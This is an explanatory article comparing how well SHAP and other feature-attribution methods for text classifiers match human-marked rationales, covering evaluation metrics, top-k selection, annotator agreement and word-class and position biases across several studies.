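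In real results, too, scores for the same explanations can differ widely between metrics. Mathew and colleagues used the attribution method LIME to explain a BERT classifier on *HateXplain*. They report an AUPRC of 0.75, a token F1 of 0.47 and an IOU F1 of 0.12.

A high AUPRC may also mean little if people marked a large share of the text, because even a random order will then put many marked words near the top. DeYoung and colleagues gave tokens random scores and got an AUPRC of 0.36 on e-SNLI and 0.59 on CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions. A model's attention weights reached 0.61 on CoS-E, only 0.02 better than random scores. LIME reached a lower AUPRC of 0.51 on e-SNLI, but that was 0.15 better than random scores.

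Rank correlation, usually Spearman's coefficient, compares two complete orderings. It replaces the scores and the graded marks with their ranks and measures how closely the ranks agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For the hotel sentence, the coefficient is 0.77. If SHAP had ranked the marked words first and in the annotators' order, it would still be only 0.88, because SHAP ranks the six unmarked words while the annotators treat them all alike. Rank correlation lowers SHAP's score for distinctions the annotators weren't asked to make. DeYoung and colleagues don't include it among their measures of agreement with human rationales. Their token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC remain in use, for example in *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods.

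### Choosing how many tokens to count

In the hotel sentence, a small change in k can turn a match into a miss and back again:

| k | Token added | Token F1 | IOU | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smoke | 0.50 | 0.33 | no |
| 2 | smelled | 0.80 | 0.67 | yes |
| 3 | but | 0.67 | 0.50 | no |
| 4 | room | 0.86 | 0.75 | yes |
| 5 | of | 0.75 | 0.60 | yes |
| 6 | our | 0.67 | 0.50 | no |

For k between 2 and 5, the only failure is at k = 3, the number of words in the reference. "But" scores just 0.02 higher than "room", a gap that could easily be noise in the SHAP calculation.

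Researchers often set k to the average number of words people marked in the dataset. Mathew and colleagues therefore use the top five tokens. *ferret* also uses the average, but keeps only tokens with positive scores. But an average doesn't fit every text. In e-SNLI, people marked four words on average, with a standard deviation of three.

Fixed values of k also make short texts look better than long ones. If two methods each choose four tokens from a five-token text, they must share at least three, while in a text of 50 tokens, two random choices would probably share none. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, therefore propose choosing k separately for each text and each method. Their rule keeps a token if it meets two conditions:

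1. Its score is higher than the scores of both neighbouring tokens, so it is a local peak.
2. Its score is above the average score in the text.

In the hotel sentence, the average is 0.047 and the rule selects "but", "smelled" and "smoke". "Room" is also above the average, but the rule skips it because the adjacent "smelled" has a higher score. The idea is that neighbouring high scores belong to one signal, so one token can represent them. However, people often mark whole phrases, and Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks may not capture this.

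They tested the rule on e-SNLI with six attribution methods, including Partition SHAP. The rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens per text for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradient, which uses the model's gradients. To measure agreement, they scored each token by the share of methods that selected it, then averaged the scores over all tokens selected by at least one method. For two methods, this "agreement@k" ranges from 0.5, when the methods share no tokens, to 1, when they select the same ones. It equals (1 + IOU)/2, so an agreement of 0.61 means an IOU of only 0.22.

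The rule mainly improved agreement for Integrated Gradient and a related method, and gave no improvement over a fixed k above 5. Agreement with people was about as good as with k fixed at the human average. The rule is still useful because researchers can apply it to a dataset that nobody has marked.

Some of the improvement came from selecting more tokens, which makes agreement easier. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, checked for this by shuffling each method's scores within every text. A method should agree more with other methods than with its own shuffled scores. Under the 2023 rule, the two methods that had gained most sometimes failed this test. All six passed when they raised the threshold from the average of all scores to the average of the positive scores. The higher threshold reduced the average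 number of tokens selected by Partition SHAP to 3.3. In the hotel sentence, the threshold rises to 0.109, which removes "but" and leaves "smelled" and "smoke", with a token F1 of 0.80.

### How far people agree with each other

Attributions that perfectly matched one person's marks would usually score worse against someone else's. In the invented example, the annotator who marked two words and the one who marked four have an IOU of exactly 0.5, so their marks would not count as a match.

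DeYoung and colleagues compared individual e-SNLI annotators with the majority vote of all three and found an average token F1 of 0.80. A method that reaches 0.80 therefore agrees with the majority about as well as a typical annotator does. The annotators' score is slightly inflated because each person's own marks count towards the majority. A method could in principle predict the majority better than one person does, since a majority vote removes individual quirks.

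Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators after allowing for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same number of marks had fallen on words at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the hotel sentence, the annotators disagree only about "room" and "of". Pairs of annotators differ in 13% of word-by-word comparisons. With 9 marks out of a possible 30, chance would produce differences in 43% of comparisons, so alpha is 1 − 0.13/0.43, or about 0.69. Alpha is well below the 87% raw agreement because most words are unmarked, and people would often agree on those by chance.

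*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.49 for the rationales in *HateXplain*, which means the annotators disagreed about half as often as chance would predict. For HateBRXplain, two experts annotated 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. They agreed more about whether a comment was offensive (alpha of 0.75) than about which words made it offensive (0.62).

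Muscato and colleagues also give average IOUs between annotators of 0.35 and 0.67. Their text names HateBRXplain for both figures, but the order of their other results suggests that 0.35 belongs to HateXplain. If so, HateXplain annotators' average IOU is below the 0.5 threshold, and their average token F1 can't be higher than about 0.52. BERT's token F1 of 0.47 with LIME then looks much less like a failure, although the comparison is rough because BERT is scored against a combined reference instead of a single annotator.

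### What changes with a graded reference

Muscato and colleagues tested how the choice of reference affects the results for hate speech classifiers. As model rationales, they used attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each token internally, rather than SHAP scores. They also trained the models to attend to the words in the reference, so changing the reference changed both the model and the standard used to judge it.

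On *HateXplain*, one training method gave these results with majority and union marks:

| Reference used in training | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Union | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The union scores far better on IOU F1 but far worse on AUPRC. With another training method, replacing majority marks with graded ones raised AUPRC from 0.75 to 0.80 and token F1 from 0.65 to 0.68, but barely changed IOU F1. On HateBRXplain, the same replacement lowered IOU F1 from 0.72 to 0.43 and token F1 from 0.75 to 0.66.

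Muscato and colleagues conclude that union and graded references generally do better. The HateBRXplain figures are a substantial exception, and the study used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A graded reference is probably still the better choice where annotators hold different opinions, because a majority vote treats a word that one person in three marked the same as a word nobody marked.

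Across the *HateXplain* models, the correlation between IOU F1 and AUPRC was also only 0.01, so a model's score on one metric was little help in predicting its score on the other.

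## How closely SHAP matches the words people mark

Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, report a 65% overlap between the words SHAP picks and the words people mark on one task, but only 7% on another, with the same kind of classifier and the same metric. They compared SHAP with attention weights, LIME and Integrated Gradients. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of a text. Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along a path from a blank input to the real text.

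### Gender stereotypes

Jeyaraj and Delany's main task was to recognise gender stereotypes in short statements. They trained a BERT classifier on 789 statements and tested it on 2,029, where it reached an F1 of 0.71. For the stereotypes the classifier recognised, crowdworkers highlighted the words that made them see the text as a stereotype. After the researchers discarded careless work, 1,371 texts had three sets of marks each. The main reference is a majority vote on each word, and 1,328 texts had at least one word that a majority had marked.

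Against this majority reference, SHAP had an average IOU of 0.376. Attention scored 0.379, Integrated Gradients 0.365 and LIME 0.324. Attention's lead over SHAP is too small to matter, and even LIME is not far behind. Jeyaraj and Delany don't state which version of SHAP they used.

These scores may be weak evidence of how SHAP ranks words. The researchers ignored stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "to"), tuned a cut-off for each method on the human marks, and counted every word above the cut-off as influential. For example, two people might mark "women" and "emotional" in the invented statement "Women are too emotional to run a company". If SHAP's cut-off were so low that all four content words passed it, the IOU would be 2/4, or 0.50. SHAP would get this respectable score even if it ranked "company" above "emotional".

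The cut-offs do seem to have been low, since the annotators generally chose fewer words than any of the methods did. The words SHAP selected also overlapped by 95% with those from Integrated Gradients and by 93% with those from attention, although the three methods work very differently. In contrast, in the 2024 study by Kamp and colleagues, Integrated Gradients had an average IOU of at most 0.18 with any other method, including SHAP. The most likely explanation for the 95% overlap is that the methods were all selecting most of the content words. A baseline that selected every content word would settle this, but Jeyaraj and Delany don't report one.

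They report an "annotator agreement" of 0.57 for these texts, though their definition is ambiguous. It probably means that, of all the words anyone marked in a text, at least two people marked 57%. The other possible reading, the number of unanimous words divided by the number of majority words, can't give more than 0.41, because only 540 of the 1,328 texts have any unanimous words. If the first reading is right, a method that selected every word anyone had marked would score 0.57 against the majority, and SHAP scores well below that.

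SHAP does even worse when the reference includes only the words that all three people marked. The four methods scored between 0.12 and 0.26 on this reference, with SHAP apparently the lowest. "Woman", "men" and "man" make up 77% of the unanimous marks, so the reference for many texts is probably a single word. If that word is "women", a method that selects four content words can't score above 0.25, even if it ranks "women" first. LIME may have done relatively well here because it selected fewer words per text than the other methods and more of the explicitly gendered ones.

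Jeyaraj and Delany also tried combining the methods. Their best combination joined SHAP's words with those from attention, then added any LIME words that Integrated Gradients did not select. It reached 0.382, compared with 0.379 for attention alone. A gain of 0.003 for the best of several combinations is weak support for their conclusion that combining methods works better.

### Hate speech and film reviews

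SHAP matched the words people marked much better on hate speech. The texts came from a white supremacist forum, and the classifier was again BERT, now with an F1 of 0.82 on hateful texts. On the 417 texts with majority words, SHAP had an IOU of 0.65, ahead of attention (0.56), Integrated Gradients (0.54) and LIME (0.44). This is SHAP's clearest win in the study. The methods can't all have selected the same words, since their scores differ too much.

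Jeyaraj and Delany attribute the good results to slurs and other strong words, such as "kill", which both people and classifiers tend to pick out. Annotators agreed with each other less here than on gender stereotypes. At least two people marked about 50% of the words that anyone marked. SHAP therefore came closer to the majority's selection than selecting every word that anyone marked would have.

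All the methods did very badly on film reviews. SHAP scored 0.09 on positive reviews and 0.07 on negative ones. Integrated Gradients was slightly better, with 0.12 and 0.08. Poor classification doesn't obviously explain these scores, because the classifier was the most accurate of the three, with an F1 of about 0.87.

Jeyaraj and Delany blame the subjectivity of the task, and their annotators did disagree a great deal. Two people marked the same word in only 92 of 850 positive reviews and 379 of 910 negative ones. But disagreement can't be the whole explanation. The annotators also disagreed more about hate speech than about gender stereotypes, yet SHAP scored much higher on hate speech.

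The length of the reviews probably matters too. Suppose two people agree on three words in a long review, and SHAP's cut-off selects thirty, including all three. The IOU is 3/30, or 0.10, about what SHAP actually scored. The 27 extra words are a real mismatch, but a different one from SHAP missing the words that people care about. IOU alone doesn't distinguish between the two, but separate figures for precision and recall would.

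### The dispute over gradient-based methods

Older studies disagree about whether SHAP matches people better than gradient-based methods do. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, found that gradients did better. They used three datasets with marked words:

| Dataset | Average tokens per text | Average tokens marked | Share marked |
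|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (inference) | 27.4 | 5.3 | 19% |
| Film reviews (sentiment) | 834.9 | 56.2 | 7% |
| Tweets (sentiment) | 20.5 | 10.0 | 49% |

They trained BERT and two older kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM, on each dataset. For SHAP, they used Shapley Value Sampling, which estimates Shapley values by random sampling. For each text, they calculated the average precision of each method's full ranking, as in the earlier hotel example, and then averaged the scores over all texts.

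With BERT, Input × Gradient agreed best with the human marks, followed by other gradient-based methods. The CNN and the LSTM showed similar trends. SHAP sampling was behind the best gradient methods, but it mattered a lot how researchers condensed the gradients into one score per token. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the gradient has a value for each number. Suppose there are only two values, +3 and −3. Their average is 0, which makes the token look irrelevant, but their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 4.2, which makes it look important.

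All the successful gradient methods used the L2 norm. When Atanasova and colleagues averaged the values instead, agreement with people dropped to about the level for networks with random weights, and sometimes below it.

By contrast, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) found in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* that only two of the methods they tested gave faithful explanations in line with human expectations. Gradient-based methods and attention gave inconsistent results. Kamp and colleagues (2023) summarise this as showing that perturbation-based methods, which alter the input as SHAP does, agree better with people. Kamp and colleagues (2024) described the two studies as reaching "fundamentally opposing conclusions" about which methods match people best.

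The 2023 study's results fall somewhere in between. Kamp and colleagues trained ten copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on e-SNLI and explained the copy whose scores were most typical. They compared each method's top tokens with the graded marks of three annotators. Partition SHAP, LIME and plain gradients agreed best with the annotators, while Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did worse. The paper doesn't make clear whether plain gradients did better or worse than SHAP.

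### What could explain the conflict

Model type alone can't explain the conflict. Attanasio and colleagues studied transformers, the model family that includes BERT, but gradients also performed best in the 2020 study when the model was BERT.

The task is a more likely explanation. Misogynistic posts, like the forum texts in the study by Jeyaraj and Delany, often contain openly abusive words. SHAP scored 0.65 on the forum texts against 0.54 for Integrated Gradients, but only 0.09 against 0.12 on positive film reviews. A study of abusive language could therefore easily favour SHAP even if a study of film reviews didn't. But the task doesn't explain why Gradient × Input was the best method on e-SNLI in 2020 and one of the worst on the same dataset in 2023.

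The sign of the scores may explain that. In 2024, Kamp and colleagues tried two thresholds, one based on the average of all scores and one that left negative scores out of the average. With plain gradients, both thresholds gave 4.58 tokens per text, so these scores were evidently never negative. With Gradient × Input, leaving out negative scores reduced the number from 6.83 to 3.51, so many of its scores were negative. Atanasova and colleagues' best version used the L2 norm, which is never negative. In both sets of results, gradient scores matched people well when they measured only the strength of a token's influence, and poorly when they also had a sign. SHAP would therefore look better than gradients in a test that used only signed gradients, but could easily look worse in one that used only L2 norms.

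SHAP scores are also signed, yet Partition SHAP did well in 2023. The poor results for signed gradients may therefore have more to do with how those methods produce signs than with the use of signs itself.

The studies also used different versions of SHAP. Shapley Value Sampling with a fixed number of random perturbations probably gives rather noisy scores on reviews of 835 tokens. Partition SHAP groups tokens, so its scores might better match the words marked by annotators who mark phrases. None of these studies ran both versions on the same texts, so the size of the version's effect is unknown.

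Finally, the metrics measure different things. Average precision counts every marked word, including those ranked low. Kamp and colleagues looked only at the top tokens, and SHAP and LIME matched people best when the number of tokens was small. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers let that number vary with each text and method. SHAP's choices are therefore more likely to resemble people's when a display highlights only two or three words than when it highlights ten.

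Atanasova and colleagues also explained the correct label for each text, even when the model had predicted another one. This affects few texts for BERT on e-SNLI, where its F1 was 0.89. But the LSTM had an F1 of only 0.57 on film reviews, so many of its explanations were for labels it had not predicted. Agreement with people was always higher for BERT than for the other two networks. It was also higher for the CNN than for the LSTM, even though the LSTM was more accurate on e-SNLI. A low agreement score can therefore reflect the model as much as the explanation method.

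The most important of these differences is probably how the gradients are condensed, followed by the task. Comparing SHAP with gradients gives no single answer, because the gap between two ways of condensing the same gradient can be larger than the gap between gradients and SHAP.

### Recent studies without SHAP

Some recent comparisons with human rationales leave SHAP out. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and attention, and mentioned SHAP only as related work. They trained a separate classifier with each method on *HateXplain* and on BullySent, a collection of posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They rewarded each classifier when its explanations matched human rationales.

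When they compared each method's top words with the human marks, the order of the methods changed completely from one dataset to the other:

| Method | IOU on *HateXplain* | IOU on BullySent |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| LIME | 0.09 | 0.27 |

LIME went from last place to first. The language models also differed between the two datasets, so the language of the posts may not be the only reason. None of these numbers is evidence about SHAP, not even LIME's, although Kamp and colleagues found LIME's choices the most similar to SHAP's. But they do show that it would be risky to expect SHAP's lead on one hate speech dataset to hold on another, particularly in a different language.

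In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) used yet another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers to the tokens. They asked 42 French speakers to classify excerpts from the Belgian press as news or opinion and to highlight the passages that led to their decision. They also gave the ten excerpts in the main comparison to 100 copies of a French language model, each trained with a different random seed.

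People highlighted fewer and longer stretches of text than the models' explanations did. They marked whole phrases such as "Il est important" ("It is important") and left most of the text blank, while the explanations spread importance over many separate tokens, most with low scores. The explanations came from relevance propagation rather than SHAP, but the finding about how people highlight text applies to any comparison with rationales. If people mark phrases and a method picks isolated words, a metric that counts tokens will give a lower score even when both point to the same part of the sentence.

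### Gaze and gradients

Gaze studies have a similar limit. *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* (Wu, Bolliger and colleagues, 2024) compared the time people spent looking at each word with gradient-based scores, not SHAP scores. The tasks were again film-review sentiment and relation extraction, and the researchers trained seven language models on the same tasks.

The highest average rank correlation was 0.61, for BERT on film reviews. On relation extraction, BERT reached 0.53. Much of the correlation on film reviews has little to do with sentiment. A BERT model that had never been trained on the rating task reached 0.55, and one with random weights reached 0.24. Word length may account for part of the 0.24, because Wu and colleagues added up the scores of a word's tokens, which favours long words, and readers also spend more time on long words.

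The correlation of 0.61 is also for the average reader. Correlations between BERT and individual readers averaged only 0.41. Readers who were better at the task did not match the models more closely. A similar comparison with SHAP would need the same checks, because SHAP word scores are also often sums over tokens.

### The SHAP results side by side

The table lists the results for SHAP itself.

| Study | Task and classifier | SHAP version | Measure | SHAP | Other methods |
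|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeyaraj and Delany | Gender stereotypes, BERT | Not stated | IOU with majority | 0.376 | Attention 0.379, Integrated Gradients 0.365, LIME 0.324 |
| Jeyaraj and Delany | Hate speech, BERT | Not stated | IOU with majority | 0.65 | Attention 0.56, Integrated Gradients 0.54, LIME 0.44 |
| Jeyaraj and Delany | Positive film reviews, BERT | Not stated | IOU with majority | 0.09 | Integrated Gradients 0.12, attention 0.09, LIME 0.05 |
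| Jeyaraj and Delany | Negative film reviews, BERT | Not stated | IOU with majority | 0.07 | Integrated Gradients 0.08, attention 0.08, LIME 0.04 |
| Kamp and colleagues (2023) | Inference, DistilBERT | Partition SHAP | Agreement of top tokens with graded marks | In the top three of six | LIME and plain gradients also in the top three |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Inference and sentiment, BERT | Shapley Value Sampling | Mean average precision | Below the best gradient methods | Input × Gradient with L2 norm highest |

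Comparisons within a row are the safest, because each row uses the same texts and marks for every method. SHAP did better than LIME in all four rows from Jeyaraj and Delany. It did better than Integrated Gradients on gender stereotypes and hate speech and worse on both kinds of film review, but three of these four gaps are small enough that a different cut-off might reverse them.

The first four rows can be compared only roughly. They share a procedure and a type of classifier, but the texts differ greatly in length and in how many words people agreed on. The drop from 0.65 to 0.07 shows that SHAP's agreement with people depends heavily on the material, but it doesn't show that SHAP explains a hate speech classifier nine times better than a sentiment classifier.

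The last two rows can't be compared directly with the others, because an IOU of 0.5 and an average precision of 0.5 mean different things. Average precision also isn't comparable across the datasets that Atanasova and colleagues used, because a random ranking would score around 0.5 on the tweets and around 0.07 on the film reviews.

All the classifiers in the table are also small by 2026 standards, and each picks a label from a fixed list. These figures therefore don't measure how closely SHAP would match human readers on a large generative model.

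## Which kinds of words and positions SHAP and people favour

Agreement may vary so much partly because SHAP and people tend to select different kinds of words, whatever the text says. Suppose a text has 24 words, eight of them nouns, and SHAP and an annotator each select four words. If both chose at random from the whole text, they would share 4 × 4 / 24 = 0.67 words on average. If both chose at random from the nouns, they would share 4 × 4 / 8 = 2, three times as many, even though neither choice was related to the label. If SHAP chose only nouns and the annotator only verbs, they would share none.

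More generally, if the choices within each class of words are random, the expected number of shared words is

$$\sum_c \frac{a_c\,h_c}{n_c}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of words of class $c$ in the text, $a_c$ is how many of them SHAP selects, and $h_c$ is how many the annotator marks.

Real choices within a word class are not random, so favouring the same classes doesn't guarantee that SHAP and annotators select the same words. For example, SHAP could select "dog" and the annotator "ball", both nouns. Favouring different classes can also hide agreement. If SHAP selects "the" in "the dog" and the annotator marks "dog", the metrics count a miss, though both selections point to the same animal.

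Three claims are easy to confuse: that SHAP favours a class of words, that people favour it, and that a word's class predicts whether SHAP and people agree about it. To favour a class means to choose its words more often than their share of the text would predict.

### Stop words and punctuation in e-SNLI

In 2024, Kamp and colleagues directly compared the words that SHAP scores highest with the words that people mark. They reused their DistilBERT classifier for e-SNLI and the same six attribution methods. For each method, they took the top four tokens in each of nearly 10,000 sentence pairs, choosing four to match the average number that people marked. For people, they took the four words marked by the most annotators.

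They then counted how many of the selected tokens were stop words, how many were punctuation, and how many belonged to each of the five parts of speech that people chose most (nouns, verbs, adjectives, determiners and adpositions, which in English are mostly prepositions). They plot the shares instead of listing them, but their test results imply these percentages:

| | Stop words | Punctuation |
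|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 1% |
| Partition SHAP | 21% | 3% |
| LIME | 20% | 4% |
| Plain gradients | 14% | 1% |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 34% | 10% |
| Integrated Gradients | 38% | 9% |
| Gradient × Input | 40% | 11% |

Partition SHAP, LIME and plain gradients resemble people in the kinds of words they favour, and the other three methods resemble each other. Punctuation makes up roughly 10% of what the second group selects, which Kamp and colleagues describe as a preference of those methods. They doubt that the classifier relies on full stops, because nearly every sentence pair contains two, whatever its label. They suspect that a method that selects a full stop has found the right area of the sentence but not the right word.

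Two full stops make up about 8% of an average text of 24.4 tokens, so a random selection would contain nearly as much punctuation as Integrated Gradients does. The difference therefore seems to come more from SHAP and people selecting little punctuation than from the other methods favouring it.

Kamp and colleagues tested the differences with chi-square tests, which compare two sets of counts with the counts one would expect if both selectors had the same preferences. Of the 36 comparisons between the two groups, 25 were significant. None of the comparisons within a group were. These are the p-values for Partition SHAP, where a value below 0.05 counts as a significant difference:

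| Partition SHAP compared with | Stop words | Punctuation | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.998 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.013 | 0.14 | 0.048 |

The first row is not strong evidence that SHAP and people favour the same kinds of words. The published statistics can be reproduced exactly by entering the percentages as counts out of 100, although each method selected close to 40,000 tokens. A test could easily detect the difference between 3% and 1% punctuation with 40,000 tokens per method, but not with 100. The punctuation test also finds no significant difference between SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The percentages are better evidence. SHAP selects stop words at a rate very close to people's and selects slightly more punctuation.

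This result covers one small classifier and one task. Kamp and colleagues note that Ramnath and colleagues (2020), using Integrated Gradients on question answering, also found about 10% punctuation, but only 10% stop words rather than about 40%. How much a method favours stop words evidently depends on the task, and the same may be true of SHAP.

### Counting phrases instead of words

If two methods regularly choose different words from the same phrase, they should agree more when compared by phrase than by token. Kamp and colleagues had good reason to expect this. In one sentence about shipyard workers unloading ships, 12 of the 13 tokens were in at least one selector's top four, but most of the selections touched the same two verb phrases. They also looked at 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships". Plain gradients selected the noun in 99% of them, while Gradient × Input selected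 the determiner in almost half of those cases.

Software split each text into short, non-overlapping phrases, with each punctuation mark as its own phrase. Texts averaged 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases. A selection "hits" a phrase if it contains at least one of the phrase's tokens, and two selections match on a phrase if both hit it.

With the number of selected tokens set separately for each text and method, average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases, and average IOU rose from 0.22 to 0.38. To estimate chance agreement, the researchers shuffled two lists of 100 items a thousand times. They marked 16 items in each list for tokens and 23 for phrases, since a selection of four tokens covers 16% of tokens and 23% of phrases. Random agreement was 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so the margin over chance grew from 0.07 to 0.12.

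These baselines are probably too easy to beat, because they assume four tokens per text, while the rule behind the 0.61 and 0.69 selected more on average. A stricter baseline, each method's agreement with its own shuffled scores, averages 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases across the six methods. Both this baseline and the real agreement rise by 0.08 from tokens to phrases, so the margin stays at 0.03. For Partition SHAP, the shuffled baseline rises from 0.56 to 0.64, while its highest agreement with another method (evidently LIME) rises only from 0.78 to 0.82. Most of the apparent gain may reflect that phrases are easier to match than tokens.

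These figures measure agreement between methods. Kamp and colleagues mostly leave agreement with people out of this test, but they report that it stayed constant when they moved from tokens to phrases, and suggest that it may already have reached its maximum with tokens. Since chance agreement is higher for phrases, an unchanged score would, if anything, mean slightly less agreement beyond chance.

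There is no evidence here that SHAP and people often choose different words from the same phrase. The e-SNLI phrases average only 1.6 tokens, which leaves little room for this to happen. People's top four words fell in an average of 3.3 phrases and SHAP's in 3.5, so people's choices were only slightly more concentrated. The result could differ for longer texts, in which annotators mark whole clauses.

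### What SHAP selects in reviews, news and sentence pairs

Dong, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainability in NLP*, studied only SHAP scores, but across more models and tasks. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on film-review sentiment, news topics and natural language inference, and calculated SHAP scores for 1,000 test texts. They examined the part of speech, position and frequency of the words with the highest scores.

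Nouns, adjectives and verbs made up a large share of the top 30% of words in every dataset and with every model. Adverbs were clearly more common among the top words in film reviews than in the other two datasets, which makes sense for a task where "barely funny" and "truly funny" get different labels. These are raw counts, so they show which word classes a reader will often see highlighted, but not whether SHAP favours them. If half the words in a news report are nouns, about half of a random selection will be nouns too.

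Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, made the missing comparison, for somewhat older models, between the parts of speech of the top words and those of all words in the test set. They used restaurant and other business reviews, film reviews, and hotel reviews that were either genuine or fake. In their plots of individual parts of speech for the models' built-in scores, such as attention weights, determiners were always rarer among the top words than in the text. The top words from SHAP and LIME were generally closer to the text's overall mix of parts of speech than those from the built-in scores, with some exceptions for BERT and for an LSTM with attention. SHAP's tendency to favour particular parts of speech may therefore be fairly weak. For neural networks, though, they used a gradient-based version of SHAP, which may not behave like Partition SHAP.

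The method used to estimate Shapley values may affect which kinds of words get the most weight. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) presents EmSHAP, another way to estimate these values, and shows a few questions where EmSHAP gives less weight to words like "the" and "in" than other methods do. The paper describes this as consistent with how people process meaning. A few examples without human annotations can't establish that, but they suggest that some of the weight SHAP gives to such words comes from the estimation method and not from the classifier.

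Dong and colleagues divided each word's position by the length of its text and averaged the results. In film reviews and news, the highest-scoring words were slightly nearer the front. In inference, they were further back, and the top 10% were further back than the top 30%. These averages don't show how the words were distributed, since words bunched at both ends of a text have the same average position as words spread evenly through it.

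The inference result may arise because the hypothesis comes after the premise and the label depends on what the hypothesis adds. People's marks in e-SNLI also favour the hypothesis, but because annotators could mark only hypothesis words in neutral pairs, which are about a third of the dataset. If SHAP generally favoured the hypothesis, its agreement with people on this dataset would therefore rise, even if it often chose the wrong word there.

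Dong and colleagues conclude that the relationship between word frequency and score is uncertain. Words with high scores often had a lower mean frequency in the training data, but the medians barely differed and the results varied between datasets and models.

They also trained a separate model to predict SHAP scores from the words of a text, their parts of speech and their positions, without using the classifier. Its top words overlapped more with SHAP's than did those of a simple method that masks one word at a time. SHAP scores are therefore partly predictable from the text. However, the model also used the words themselves, so this result doesn't show how much part of speech and position contribute.

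### Texts with nothing to find

SHAP may select many nouns in real texts because the classifier depends on them. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tried to rule this out by using random texts with random labels. Each text had 20 tokens. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third put different punctuation marks in random order. Since no word or position is related to the label, an unbiased method should select all of them equally often.

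They tested Partition SHAP, LIME, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, and the versions of the last two that multiply the gradients by the input. For each method they trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT ten times, recorded the single highest-scoring token in each test text, and measured how far the results were from an even spread. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance, usually defined as

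$$\mathrm{JS}(P,U)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i U_i\log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}}$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of texts in which the top token is word $i$ (or is at position $i$), $U_i$ is that share under an even spread, and $M_i$ is the average of the two. The distance is 0 for an even spread and can't exceed 1. If a method's top token were a full stop in 60% of texts and a comma in 40%, the distance would be about 0.09.

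The table gives the distances for Partition SHAP, with the average of all six methods in brackets.

| Random texts made of | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.22 (0.15) | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.03 (0.15) |
| Full stops, commas | 0.26 (0.31) | 0.26 (0.31) | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.06) |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.23 (0.30) | 0.10 (0.06) | 0.19 (0.19) | 0.22 (0.29) |

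SHAP barely distinguished full stops from commas. With BERT, the distance was 0.02, or a split of roughly 52% to 48%. Its position bias was larger, with a distance of 0.26 over 20 places, so a typical place held the top token about 3 percentage points more or less often than the expected 5%. Plain gradients were much more biased, with position distances of up to 0.66. The distances measure how strong a preference is, not which tokens or positions it favours, but on BERT the position bias mostly favoured the end of the text.

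These classifiers had learned nothing, so a second experiment used real sentences and classifiers that recognised texts about cause and effect with F1 scores above 0.98. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences of the same kind and tested all six orders, so each sentence appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end. For causal texts on ModernBERT, SHAP had the largest position bias of the six methods, at 0.11, compared with 0.01 for LIME. A bias of 0.11 would result if one position held the top token in about 45% of texts instead of 33%.

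A position bias like this should lower agreement with an annotator who marks evidence wherever it occurs. But the experiments involved no annotators, so the size of this effect is unknown. The measured bias also combines the method's bias with the model's, as Kamp and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether word class predicts agreement

The 2025 experiments support the claim that SHAP has its own biases, mainly towards certain positions in the text. Dong and colleagues' results support a weaker claim about word classes because they didn't correct for how common each class is. Neither study examined which words or positions people favour. Kamp and colleagues' 2024 study is the only one here that covers both SHAP and people. It shows that on e-SNLI, both largely avoid punctuation and select stop words at about the same rate.

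It supports the third claim only indirectly. The three methods that select the most human-like mix of words are also the three that agreed best with people in the 2023 study by Kamp and colleagues. But with only six methods on one dataset, many other differences between the methods could explain that. Some of the relationship is also automatic, because two selectors that choose the same words necessarily choose the same classes of words. And a more similar mix doesn't always mean closer agreement, since plain gradients were among the best three despite selecting clearly fewer stop words than people did.

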